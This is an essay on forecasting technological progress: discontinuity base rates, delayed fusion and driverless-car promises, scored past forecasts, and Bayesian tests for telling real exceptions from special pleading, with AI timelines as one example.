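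Both curves turned out to be wrong. Ship size did not go to infinity in 1869, and no ship was longer than the Great Eastern until 1899. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* uses that 41-year wait as the size of the jump. A forecaster in 1857 would have had only the earlier data and no sure way to choose between the curves.

AI Impacts fitted straight lines to the seven events in the table whose two figures differ. If growth was instead exponential in all seven, only four of the table's ten events stay clearly above a century, and the 1919 flight is right at the boundary. AI Impacts preferred the straight line in each case but gave exponential growth a weight of 20% to 48%, so some of these decisions were close. The missile's 500 years come from a line through crossings made between 1937 and 1945, and eight years of data are a weak basis for projecting five centuries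 ahead.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes a jump of a given size count for more in a slow-moving technology than in a fast one. Warships had been growing by about 0.4% a year, so a ship only 53% larger than expected would have counted as a century ahead. A technology that doubles every two years would need to improve by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, to count as a century ahead. A sudden tenfold improvement in such a technology would count as less than seven years of progress and would not appear among the 88 jumps, even though it could matter a great deal.

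### A less selective sample

AI Impacts looked for trends that people already suspected of containing sudden jumps, so its 32% figure is much too high for an ordinary technology. AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls the figure an upper bound.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big. He then assumed that about a third of these would hold up under a check as strict as AI Impacts', which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

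The one-third figure is a guess, but AI Impacts' totals support it, because 14 of its 39 large jumps (36%) were also robust. Eight of Sempere's technologies also appeared in AI Impacts' project, which had found large, robust jumps in three of them. The first step of his survey is weaker, because he relied on quick judgement instead of measurements and suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. His list also consists of technologies important enough for an encyclopedia, which probably raises the rate further.

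### What tends to come before and after

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes four regularities that he noticed while working on the AI Impacts project.

The first version of a new technology is usually almost useless. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser was too dim for a publishable photograph. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Manhattan Project had to produce a usable bomb from very scarce material. Improvement speeds up after the first version. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but about every six months for some fifteen years after the laser appeared in 1960. Computer chips, however, improved smoothly through several changes of technology.

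Korzekwa also found that lesser-known advances often come shortly before a famous one, and that experts disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. The engineers of the 1858 cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, which contributed to the cable's failure. Korzekwa put the chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong at about 50%.

The first two patterns are more useful to a forecaster than the last two. A poor first version is weak evidence that a technology will stay poor, and someone who dismissed the 1858 cable because it took 16 hours to send 98 words would have been wrong within a decade. The patterns about what comes beforehand are harder to use because Korzekwa studied successes. Experts also disagree about projects that fail, so their disagreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1 unless they disagree more often before a success.

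Grace found some support for the second pattern. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should raise the starting point and also consider a faster trend from there.

The faster trend may not last, however. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts progress at 0.41 K a year before the 1987 jump and 5.7 K a year after it. At the new rate, the record would have passed room temperature in about 2022. Instead, the record at ordinary pressure reached 133 K in 1993 and stayed there until this year. *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* (James, 2026) reports that physicists at the University of Houston have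 now reached 151 K. Similarly, pyramid builders after Djoser more than doubled the height record in about a century, and then nobody beat the new record for nearly four thousand years.

### A range for one technology

Sempere's 8% and AI Impacts' 32% give a range for the chance that a technology has a large, robust jump at some point in its history. Forecasters usually need the chance over a shorter period. In Sempere's sample, excluding printing, the first big discontinuity came on average 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. That is roughly 1% a year for technologies that have such a jump. Multiplying by 8% and 32% gives about 0.1% and 0.3% a year, or 1% to 3% a decade.

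The AI Impacts data give a similar figure. Since 1858, nine events have produced 11 large, robust jumps in 38 trends. If every trend covered the whole period to 2018, that would be about 0.2% a year, or 2% a decade. Many of the trends cover less, which would raise the figure, while the way the researchers chose them makes it too high for technologies in general. (Grace's own average of 0.1% a year includes several trends with long, poorly recorded early histories.)

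These figures apply to one measure of one technology, and a forecaster should adjust them to the measure in question:

- Sizes and other single features of products jump most. AI Impacts had 16 trends of this kind, and they account for 73 of its 88 jumps. Six trends that tracked the overall performance of products had no large jumps at all.
- A rival technology that is improving faster, and has only to pass some threshold before it can compete, is a reason to go far above 3%.
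- A trend that has consistently followed a line or an exponential curve was about half as likely to contain a jump as one whose shape kept changing.
- The chance that at least one of several measures will jump is higher than the chance for any one of them. With five independent measures at 2% each, it is nearly 10%.

Sempere made this kind of adjustment for AI, though he said he had not done it in a principled way. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI is a technology with a large, robust jump to about 30%, and put the chance of the jump at perhaps 2% a year if it is. For most technologies, the base rate justifies a small probability at the far end of a forecast and hardly changes the central estimate.

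### A jump in a metric and a jump in its effects

A technology can break a record by a wide margin and change very little. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it and it began laying telegraph cables. The Paris Gun fired shells about 40 kilometres into the air, but they were small and too inaccurate to hit a target much smaller than a city.

Large effects can also arrive without a jump. AI Impacts found no break of ten years or more in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, partly because the previous treatment, though terrible to take, already worked. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, and this faster growth mattered more than any single jump. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that drew many researchers to neural networks in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very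 short trend.

Nuclear weapons may not have broken the trend in cost per ton of TNT equivalent, though they did jump on another measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 money, compared with about $10,400 for TNT. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises the bombs' figure to $111,000. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) guesses that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because they have already looked hard for improvements. She adds that nuclear weapons may be an exception, since one aircraft could do what had taken a large fleet, and aircraft and crews cost far more than the explosives they carried.

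Critics of the project argue that, with enough searching, someone can find a smooth measure for any event, so calling it continuous explains nothing. This objection is fair when the researcher picks the measure afterwards, but weaker when a forecaster chooses one beforehand and sticks to it. The critics also point out that progress can look gradual to engineers and sudden to everyone else. The American warships that steamed into Edo Bay in 1853 broke no important record for ship size, but they upended Japanese politics within a few years. A government or company that wants to know whether it will have time to react should therefore forecast when the technology will reach it. The arrival may come long after the record and be much more abrupt.

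## Discounting promised arrival dates: fusion power, driverless cars and past forecasts

The people who build a new technology usually announce when it will arrive, and a forecaster has to decide how much to believe them. They know things about their parts and plans that a count of past years leaves out, but they also gain when investors, governments and customers believe the date. Fusion power and driverless cars are the best-known cases of late arrival. Fusion has yet to supply any electricity, while driverless taxis now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

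### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes Arthur C. Clarke, who in 1960 imagined factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before 2000. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century. In 2014 the arms maker Lockheed Martin said it could have a prototype small enough to fit on a truck within five years, but no such prototype has appeared.

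Fusion researchers often reply that their dates depended on funding they never received. In 1976, US government planners estimated when a demonstration plant could run at different levels of spending. With as much money as engineers could usefully spend, it would run in 1990, and on a moderate budget in 2005. At the lowest level it would never run, and actual spending fell below even that. This is a fair defence of the engineers, but the dates still fail as forecasts, because a forecaster has to multiply the chance of success with the money by the chance that the money arrives.

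ITER, the large experimental reactor that 35 countries are building in southern France, has had more steady support. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds, though it will not generate electricity. In 2006 the partners expected to start the machine in 2016. They have since adopted three schedules:

| Schedule set in | First operation | First use of deuterium–tritium fuel | Years left until that fuel |
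|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 |

Between 2006 and 2024, the planned start of operation at ITER, the international fusion reactor, slipped by 18 years, so it was as far away in 2024 as it had been in 2006. The planned start of operation with deuterium-tritium fuel was only two years closer in 2024 than it had been in 2010.

The latest delay is smaller than it looks, though. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* compares the old start date of 2025 with the new one of 2034. ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) explains that the 2025 start would have been a brief hydrogen test at 1/150 of full current, followed by years of further assembly, while the 2034 start is for a much more complete machine. Full magnetic energy has been delayed by three years, from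 2033 to 2036, and the use of deuterium-tritium fuel by four.

The US National Ignition Facility, which fires 192 lasers at a tiny fuel capsule, was finished in 2009. Its builders planned that by the end of September 2012 the capsule would release more fusion energy than the lasers put in. They achieved this on 5 December 2022, after about four times as long as planned, when the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the capsule released 3.15. The lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion output was about 1% of the electricity used.

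That is still roughly the position for power plants. In November 2026 the UK's fusion agency invited bids for £138 million of work on its prototype plant, which it hopes to run by 2040. *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (nuclear-news, 2026) noted that nobody had yet built a reactor that generates more power than it consumes. Private companies have set earlier dates. The American firm Commonwealth Fusion Systems aimed in 2021 to demonstrate net energy in 2025, but by 2025 it had moved the date to 2027. Its rival Helion said in 2021 that its next machine would show a net gain in electricity in 2024, which it has not done. In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028.

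### Driverless cars

Car and technology companies made most of their boldest promises between 2015 and 2019.

| Promise made | By whom | Promise | Position when the date came |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's cars needed a driver ready to take over |
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheel or pedals, in high volume, by 2021 | A small service in Miami with safety drivers |
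| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Almost none |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | No public service; first public rides in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo, Google's sister company | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Hundreds of cars |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None |

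Some of the companies never delivered the driverless cars they had promised. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

A sceptic who forecast no change in 2016 would have been right about all six promises but wrong about the technology. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, about twice as many as a year earlier. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Together these rides equal about 0.25% of the roughly 270 million trips a week, including food deliveries, that Uber was handling at the time.

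The million trips a day that Waymo's Jaguars were supposed to make possible equal seven million a week, 17.5 times the service's volume in February 2026. If that volume kept doubling every year, it would reach seven million in 2030, about eight to ten years late. Forecasting no change worked poorly for whether driverless taxis would exist, but for about a decade it worked quite well for whether most people would notice them.

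### Why announced dates run early

Competition for funding favours early dates even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose ten teams estimate how long a machine will take to build, and their estimates scatter around the true answer of 20 years with a standard deviation of five years. If the funder backs the team with the shortest schedule, the announced date will on average be only about 12 years away. Real teams also know that short schedules win funding, which makes the problem worse.

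Publicity can drop the conditions attached to a promised date. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published its first strategy for fusion. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, explains that the Commission wants rules, finance and industrial support in place by 2034 so that companies can build plants, and that the date is "not a target for generating electricity". The next day, the full headline of The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap, pledging power plants and pilot facilities* (2026) gave 2034 as the date for the plants. Anyone who relies on such headlines to score European fusion promises in 2035 could record a missed deadline that the Commission never set. Forecasters should therefore check the original announcement before discounting a promised date.

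The main cause is probably that planners underestimate the work between a first success and a useful product. ITER's managers blamed their delays on the pandemic, on parts that nobody had made before and on faults that needed repair, but they also admitted that some of the planning had been "too optimistic". In a slide presentation, Alain Becoulet of ITER listed "unrealistic plans" among the causes. If a machine needs ten new components, each with an independent 90% chance of arriving on schedule, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will be on time. The project is therefore likely to be late even though each supplier is right to feel confident.

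With driverless cars, the slow part was proving that they were safe. American drivers kill about one person per hundred million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. At 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles, the answer is

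ln(20)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a driver, less than half that distance. Companies can learn faster from crashes and injuries, which are more common than deaths, and Waymo does. But an impressive demonstration drive takes only an afternoon, and people who extrapolated from demonstrations were looking at the easy part of developing driverless cars.

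### Scored lists of past forecasts

Fusion and driverless cars are famous because they were late, so they are a poor basis for estimating how late technologies usually are. Several researchers have instead taken long lists of old forecasts and scored every one.

The best-known list of past forecasts is from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how a panel of experts had rated them. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight panellists marked each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and about 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or better. Direct satellite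 television and business use of computers scored best, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives scored worst.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. If each forecast is assigned a probability of 92%, the list has a Brier score of about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to every forecast. He acknowledges that the wording allows a more charitable interpretation. He also notes that nobody knows how hard the forecasts looked in 1967, because no other group forecast the same list.

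About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, against fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to the costs of computing and communication, which were already falling steadily in 1967 and so gave forecasters a trend to extend. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, makes a similar point about the same forecasters. Someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of progress would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

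Results for military technology look much more encouraging. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, examined 81 forecasts for 2020 that five sources, one of them a novel, had made in the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists scored how far each had come true, allowing partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

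However, they counted a technology as available if any developed country had a tested system, had one on sale or was operating one, even experimentally. By that standard, Waymo's service in Phoenix would have made a 2016 forecast of "driverless taxis by 2021" entirely true. They also left out forecasts too vague to judge, and probably lowered the score by deleting qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made".

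Kott and Perconti also report results from a stricter test. In 2013, Fye and three co-authors looked at forecasts that named a year, and counted one as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period either side of that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 therefore had to come true between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, and only 14% of longer ones. The 14% is far below Kott and Perconti's 76% largely because Fye's test required the technology to arrive near the forecast date, while theirs required only that it exist by then. Neither study measures how many important technologies nobody forecast, which Kott and Perconti call a serious gap in their own work.

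The one study that directly compared status-quo forecasts with forecasts of change found no significant difference in their accuracy. That study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), also found that fewer than half of Americans' predictions from that period had come true or were coming true. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts were hardly more accurate than anyone else.

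### How the scorer affects the score

Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the far future. He commissioned the forecasting group Arb Research to find and score the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, mostly about events thirty or more years ahead. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. His percentages leave out the predictions that Arb called ambiguous or near misses, and the last column below counts them as wrong.

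| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the unclear cases | Success rate if all unclear cases are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought these results were "fine", given how little work the writers had put into their forecasts. He expects today's forecasters of AI to do better, because they weigh evidence and state probabilities.

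Dan Luu, a software engineer, got far lower scores from a different set of people. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and counted near misses as misses. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu objects that Karnofsky reads the results too generously. He thinks many of the writers' predictions that Arb marked right are too vague to be wrong, including one that is a string of questions about computers in sport. He also found that in a published scoring of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which Karnofsky had cited as evidence of a mediocre to fine record, raters on average considered only 3 of the 105 predictions true.

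Luu is right that vague predictions inflate a score, and a forecaster who cares about dates should use his stricter standard. But his sample is not neutral either, since people become famous futurists by making bold claims, and his lowest scores belong to writers who expected everything to accelerate. He also doesn't adjust his percentages for difficulty. A 40% hit rate is excellent for events that a sensible prior puts at 5%, but poor for events that it puts at 70%. Arb did rate the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5. On the two hardest grades, Clarke was right 58% of the time, Asimov 48% and Heinlein 6%, excluding unclear cases as before. But those grades are the scorers' guesses about how far a prediction departed from what people expected at the time.

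Luu's best scorers either worked on the technology they were forecasting and knew it in detail, like Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, or mostly bet against other people's dramatic predictions, like the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%. Caplan's approach is close to forecasting no change, and it succeeds as long as other people bet on dramatic changes that don't come.

Kurzweil's forecasts of human lifespan have slipped, as ITER's schedule has. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 his date was 2029, so the forecast had slipped by 18 years over a 15-year period.

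### Predicted dates for human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when machines would match human intelligence. They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that both groups favoured dates about 15 to 25 years away. The first conclusion is wrong, though many people still quote it. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the spreadsheet column they had used recorded how people reached their predictions, not whether they were experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Some people, including Kurzweil, were in both groups.

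Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, but we would expect this pattern if people who think general AI is near are more likely to work on it. In that case, their optimism comes only partly from what they learned on the job. The data gave little support to the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy Armstrong and Sotala could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

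A predicted arrival date that always stays about twenty years away is weak evidence. If researchers would say "twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010 alike, their answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1, as does a sceptic's automatic "no", because they would say the same thing whether or not the technology was close. The receding date also doesn't show that the technology will never come, so a forecaster needs other evidence.

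### Updating after a missed date

Suppose someone in 2016 gave a technology a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, 25% of arriving in the forty years after that, and 15% of arriving later still or never. Ten years pass without it. The first possibility is now impossible, and the other two predicted exactly what happened, so their ratio of 25 to 15 stays the same. Dividing each by the 40% that remains gives

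25/40 = 62.5% and 15/40 = 37.5%.

The forecaster was more likely wrong than right about the first decade, and should still think that the technology will probably arrive within forty years. A missed date says more about timing than about whether the technology will ever come. But the miss does raise the chance of "later or never" to two and a half times what it was, and further misses raise it again. If the 25% is spread evenly over the forty years, the probabilities develop like this:

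| Years without arrival | Arrives in the next ten years | Arrives after that, within fifty years of the start | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 10 | 16% | 47% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 19% | 37% | 44% |
| 30 | 23% | 23% | 55% |

(The slow rise in the second column comes from spreading the 25% evenly. A forecaster who made the chances fall over time would not get it.)

Promoters usually ignore the fall from 60% to 16% in the probability of arrival within the next ten years. Someone who misses a ten-year date and then announces another with the same confidence has gone from 16% back to 60%, which takes new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to justify. Such evidence existed for driverless cars, because by the time the old dates had passed, Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver, which made a much larger service far more likely. The National Ignition Facility's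 2022 result was weaker evidence for fusion power stations, because the hardest remaining problems, such as firing the lasers several times a second and making tritium fuel, were hardly any closer to being solved.

A missed date is also evidence about the person who gave it. The 60% might be an average of two views that the forecaster trusted equally, a promoter's 90% and a sceptic's 30%. The miss had a 10% chance on the promoter's view and a 70% chance on the sceptic's, so the weight on the promoter's view should fall from 1/2 to 1/8, which is a larger drop than most audiences make.

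### How large the discount should be

The evidence supports different discounts for different claims:

- **A date within ten years.** On Fye's figures, dated forecasts come true roughly on schedule a little under 40% of the time. Those forecasts were mostly not promoters' own, so a company's announcement about its own product should usually start lower.
- **A date more than ten years away.** About 15% is a reasonable chance that it arrives near the stated year. The chance that it exists in some form by then can be much higher.
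- **Information technology with a steady fall in cost.** Little discount is justified, because forecasters in this field have been right about four times in five, and sometimes too cautious.
- **A first-of-a-kind machine.** General Motors took about twice as long as it had promised to offer robotaxi rides, ITER's start will take nearly three times as long as its partners expected in 2006, and the National Ignition Facility took four times as long. Doubling the remaining time is a sensible central estimate, with a substantial chance of much longer. These are cases people remember for being late, so the factor may be too high for ordinary projects.
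- **Wide use.** This needs a separate and later date than the first working example, by a decade or more if the technology has to prove its safety or needs new factories.

For fusion, these figures give a high estimate and a count of past years gives a low one. Counting from Bhabha's prediction in 1955, Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance of a working fusion power station within the next ten years. Fye's figures would put the chance near 38% if the companies' dates were typical forecasts, but they aren't, because they come from promoters and concern something no one has done. A forecaster without inside knowledge might say 15% to 20%, and would need a good reason to go above a third. By the same reasoning, the UK's prototype, promised in 14 years, is more likely to start running in the 2050s than in 2040.

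Discounting can go too far, especially when it becomes a habit of expecting less of every technology. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that forecasts are generally too optimistic, but notes that wireless phones and computers surprised even some of the people who built them. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found errors in both directions in American forecasts since 1950, with factory integration systems falling short in the 1980s and the internet spreading far faster than expected in the 1990s. Solar power beat its official projections for two decades, yet participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk expected too much of other climate technologies. In most cases where a technology beat its forecasts, the product was small and sold in huge numbers, and each sale helped pay for a cheaper version.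 None of this has been true of fusion reactors, which cost billions each.

Interim deadlines are the best way to judge whether a project's promised date deserves a smaller discount, because they come due long before it. ITER is doing well against its new schedule so far. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that in July engineers installed the sixth of the nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, with the last due about a year later. If the last section is also on time, 2034 will look more believable than any earlier start date did at the same stage, although engineers will still have to cool, test and run a machine nearly ten times the size of any before it.

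## Telling a justified exception from special pleading

Backers of a new project often argue that the usual discount shouldn't apply to it. They may point to a stronger magnet or a better sensor, or claim that nothing like their technology has existed before, so the record of older ones doesn't apply. Sometimes they are right. Special pleading is claiming an exception to a general rule without a reason that anyone could check, and at first it sounds much like a justified exception.

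### How a claim escapes the evidence

*This Time Is Different* (2009), a history of financial crises by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, covers 66 countries over as much as eight centuries and counts at least 250 defaults by governments on foreign debt since 1800. Before one crisis after another, lenders and officials said the old limits on debt no longer applied, because policymakers had learned from past mistakes or finance had become more sophisticated. The book shows that able people make this claim sincerely when being wrong does the most harm. It doesn't measure how often the claim is wrong, because it is a record of crises, and nobody counted the times when people made the claim and no crisis followed.

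The objection to "this has never happened before" is that it can protect a forecast from all evidence. Likelihood ratios show how much evidence should move the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of breaking with the past. A striking result within two years has a 50% chance if the technology will break with the past and a 10% chance if it won't. A striking result therefore multiplies the odds by 5, from 1 to 4 up to 5 to 4, and raises the probability to 56%. Two quiet years multiply the odds by 50/90 and lower the probability to 12%. The overall chance of a striking result is 18%, so the average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, is still 20%.

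Some promoters treat a striking result as proof and quiet years as a sign that a break is coming. The probability of a break can't rise in both cases. If the claim fits both outcomes as well as the status quo does, the likelihood ratio is 1 each time, and the probability stays at 20% however many years go by.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves such a claim at its prior probability, so critics are wrong to treat it as refuted, as they often do. That prior may be low for most announced revolutions, but it still needs a basis, such as the base rates for broken trends.

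### The status quo can escape the evidence too

In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the dangers of advanced AI, argued about whether its effects would build up gradually. Christiano had predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected no such warning. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he objects that people can always find a precursor after a break. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. It added little to the AI techniques of its day, so a history of the techniques looks smooth, but it broke the trend in how well programs played Go. If "there were precursors" would be true after any event, it also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

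In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano answered that very little money had gone into Go programs before, which left a lot of room for quick progress. This improves his position because it turns "progress is smooth" into a testable rule. It implies smooth progress in crowded fields and possible jumps in neglected ones, and anyone can measure how crowded a field is beforehand.

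The two sides also disagree about which past cases are comparable. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* revisits a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson compared AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which each invention helped people make the next over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky prefers to compare humans with chimpanzees. In 2021 he said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. People who expect gradual change answer that evolution was not optimizing for such effects, while AI companies are. Yudkowsky replies that they explain away an awkward case and then go back to assuming smooth progress without arguing for it.

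Hanson's set contains two or three transitions and Yudkowsky's contains one. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher on long-term risks from AI, argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that calling either one a reference class is too generous. The "outside view" originally meant forecasting from a base rate alone, ignoring the details of the present case. Its reputation comes from cases with large samples and close similarities, but with small samples or loose similarities it is only analogy.

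He then lists what people had come to call the outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to expert surveys, averaging several methods, and adjusting by feel for other people's supposed biases. He also lists the "anti-weirdness heuristic", which means doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears both on this list and on his list of "inside views". He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of the term he had seen involved a reference class. He objects that people trust the other methods because reference-class forecasting has a good record, though that record doesn't support those methods. He still thinks each method has its uses, and asks people to name the one they are using.

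Choosing a reference class after the argument has started can shift a forecast more than most evidence does. If one plausible class gives a base rate of 2% and another gives 30%, switching from the first to the second multiplies the odds by 21. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down the classes before working out their rates, or by using a list that somebody else compiled for another purpose, as Sempere did with Wikipedia's history of technology.

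### Who bears the burden of proof

Commenters on a forum post about *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of AI forecasts by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, argued over why the people most worried about AI trusted multi-step arguments more than the sceptics did. One suspected special pleading if the worried group trusted such arguments only about AI. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves. Nobody has ever built human-level AI, or a technology that could wipe out humanity, or a cheap, easily copied weapon that killed millions. A sceptic can point to that record, while anyone who expects a departure from it has to explain, in several steps, how it would happen.

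The first commenter accepted this but said it didn't help the worried side. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and forecasters get no credit for defending the harder position.

Both commenters make a valid but incomplete point. In a forecast, the burden of proof is the prior odds. A claim that starts at 1% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach an even chance, and one that starts at 10% needs a ratio of 9. Once the prior reflects the record, the claim carries no additional burden of proof. Several precedents can also count as only one. The commenter's list had separate entries for human-level AI and superintelligence, but the second adds nothing, because if nobody has built human-level AI, nobody has built superintelligence.

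The conclusion of a long argument becomes less likely with each uncertain step, just as a schedule with many parts becomes less likely to be met. Five steps at 80% each leave the conclusion at 33%, though two independent arguments of that strength would raise it to 55%. The sceptic's forecast can also depend on several steps. The worried participants began the summary of their case by saying that survival requires many things to go right.

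The default can change as evidence accumulates. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that "AI cannot do X" was once a fair null hypothesis but that the burden of proof has now moved to those who still hold it. The proposed mechanism is to pay enough people to record themselves doing a task and then train AI on the recordings. Shifting the burden is a reasonable way to revise a base rate after many such claims have failed. The blogger also remarks that nobody has offered a reason why AI could not do any given human task, but this is weaker evidence because people rarely know in advance why a machine will fail.

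### Five tests

The tests below apply to anyone who claims an exception, and most of them work equally well on someone who denies one.

| Test | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| A named mechanism that past cases lacked | "Carbon dioxide is rising much faster than it did in the record" | "Nothing like this has existed before" |
| Dated predictions that the status-quo view makes unlikely | An event, a deadline and a probability well above the other side's | "Sooner than people think" |
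| A statement of what would count against the claim | A result, named in advance, that would lower the probability by a stated amount | Every miss becomes a delay |
| The same standard for rival claims | The same kind of argument would persuade its holder on an unrelated subject | Long arguments count only when they favour one's own side |
| Survival of scrutiny by people with no stake | Outsiders who study the case move towards it | Only people who gain from the claim accept it |

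A new feature justifies an exception to the base rate only if it affects the quantity being forecast. Dot-com investors were right that the internet was new, but companies still needed to make profits. The feature must also be new relative to the cases in the base rate. Nearly every delayed fusion project improved on the one before in some way, so the base rate already reflects improvements like a better magnet. A better magnet justifies an exception only if it removes the cause of the earlier delays.

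A dated prediction is a better test of a claimed exception when the two sides give the event very different probabilities. If both sides expect the event, it should change nobody's mind when it happens. A correct prediction doubles the odds of the claim if its supporters gave the event twice the probability their rivals did. Five such predictions, if independent, multiply the odds by 32, which would raise a claim from 1% to about 24%.

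Someone who says in advance what would count against their claimed exception can't easily reinterpret a failed prediction afterwards. It also matters how much they say a failure would change their view, because people often admit that it "would be some evidence" and then barely change their minds. A prediction with a deadline forty years away technically states what would count against the exception, but it doesn't help someone who must decide this year.

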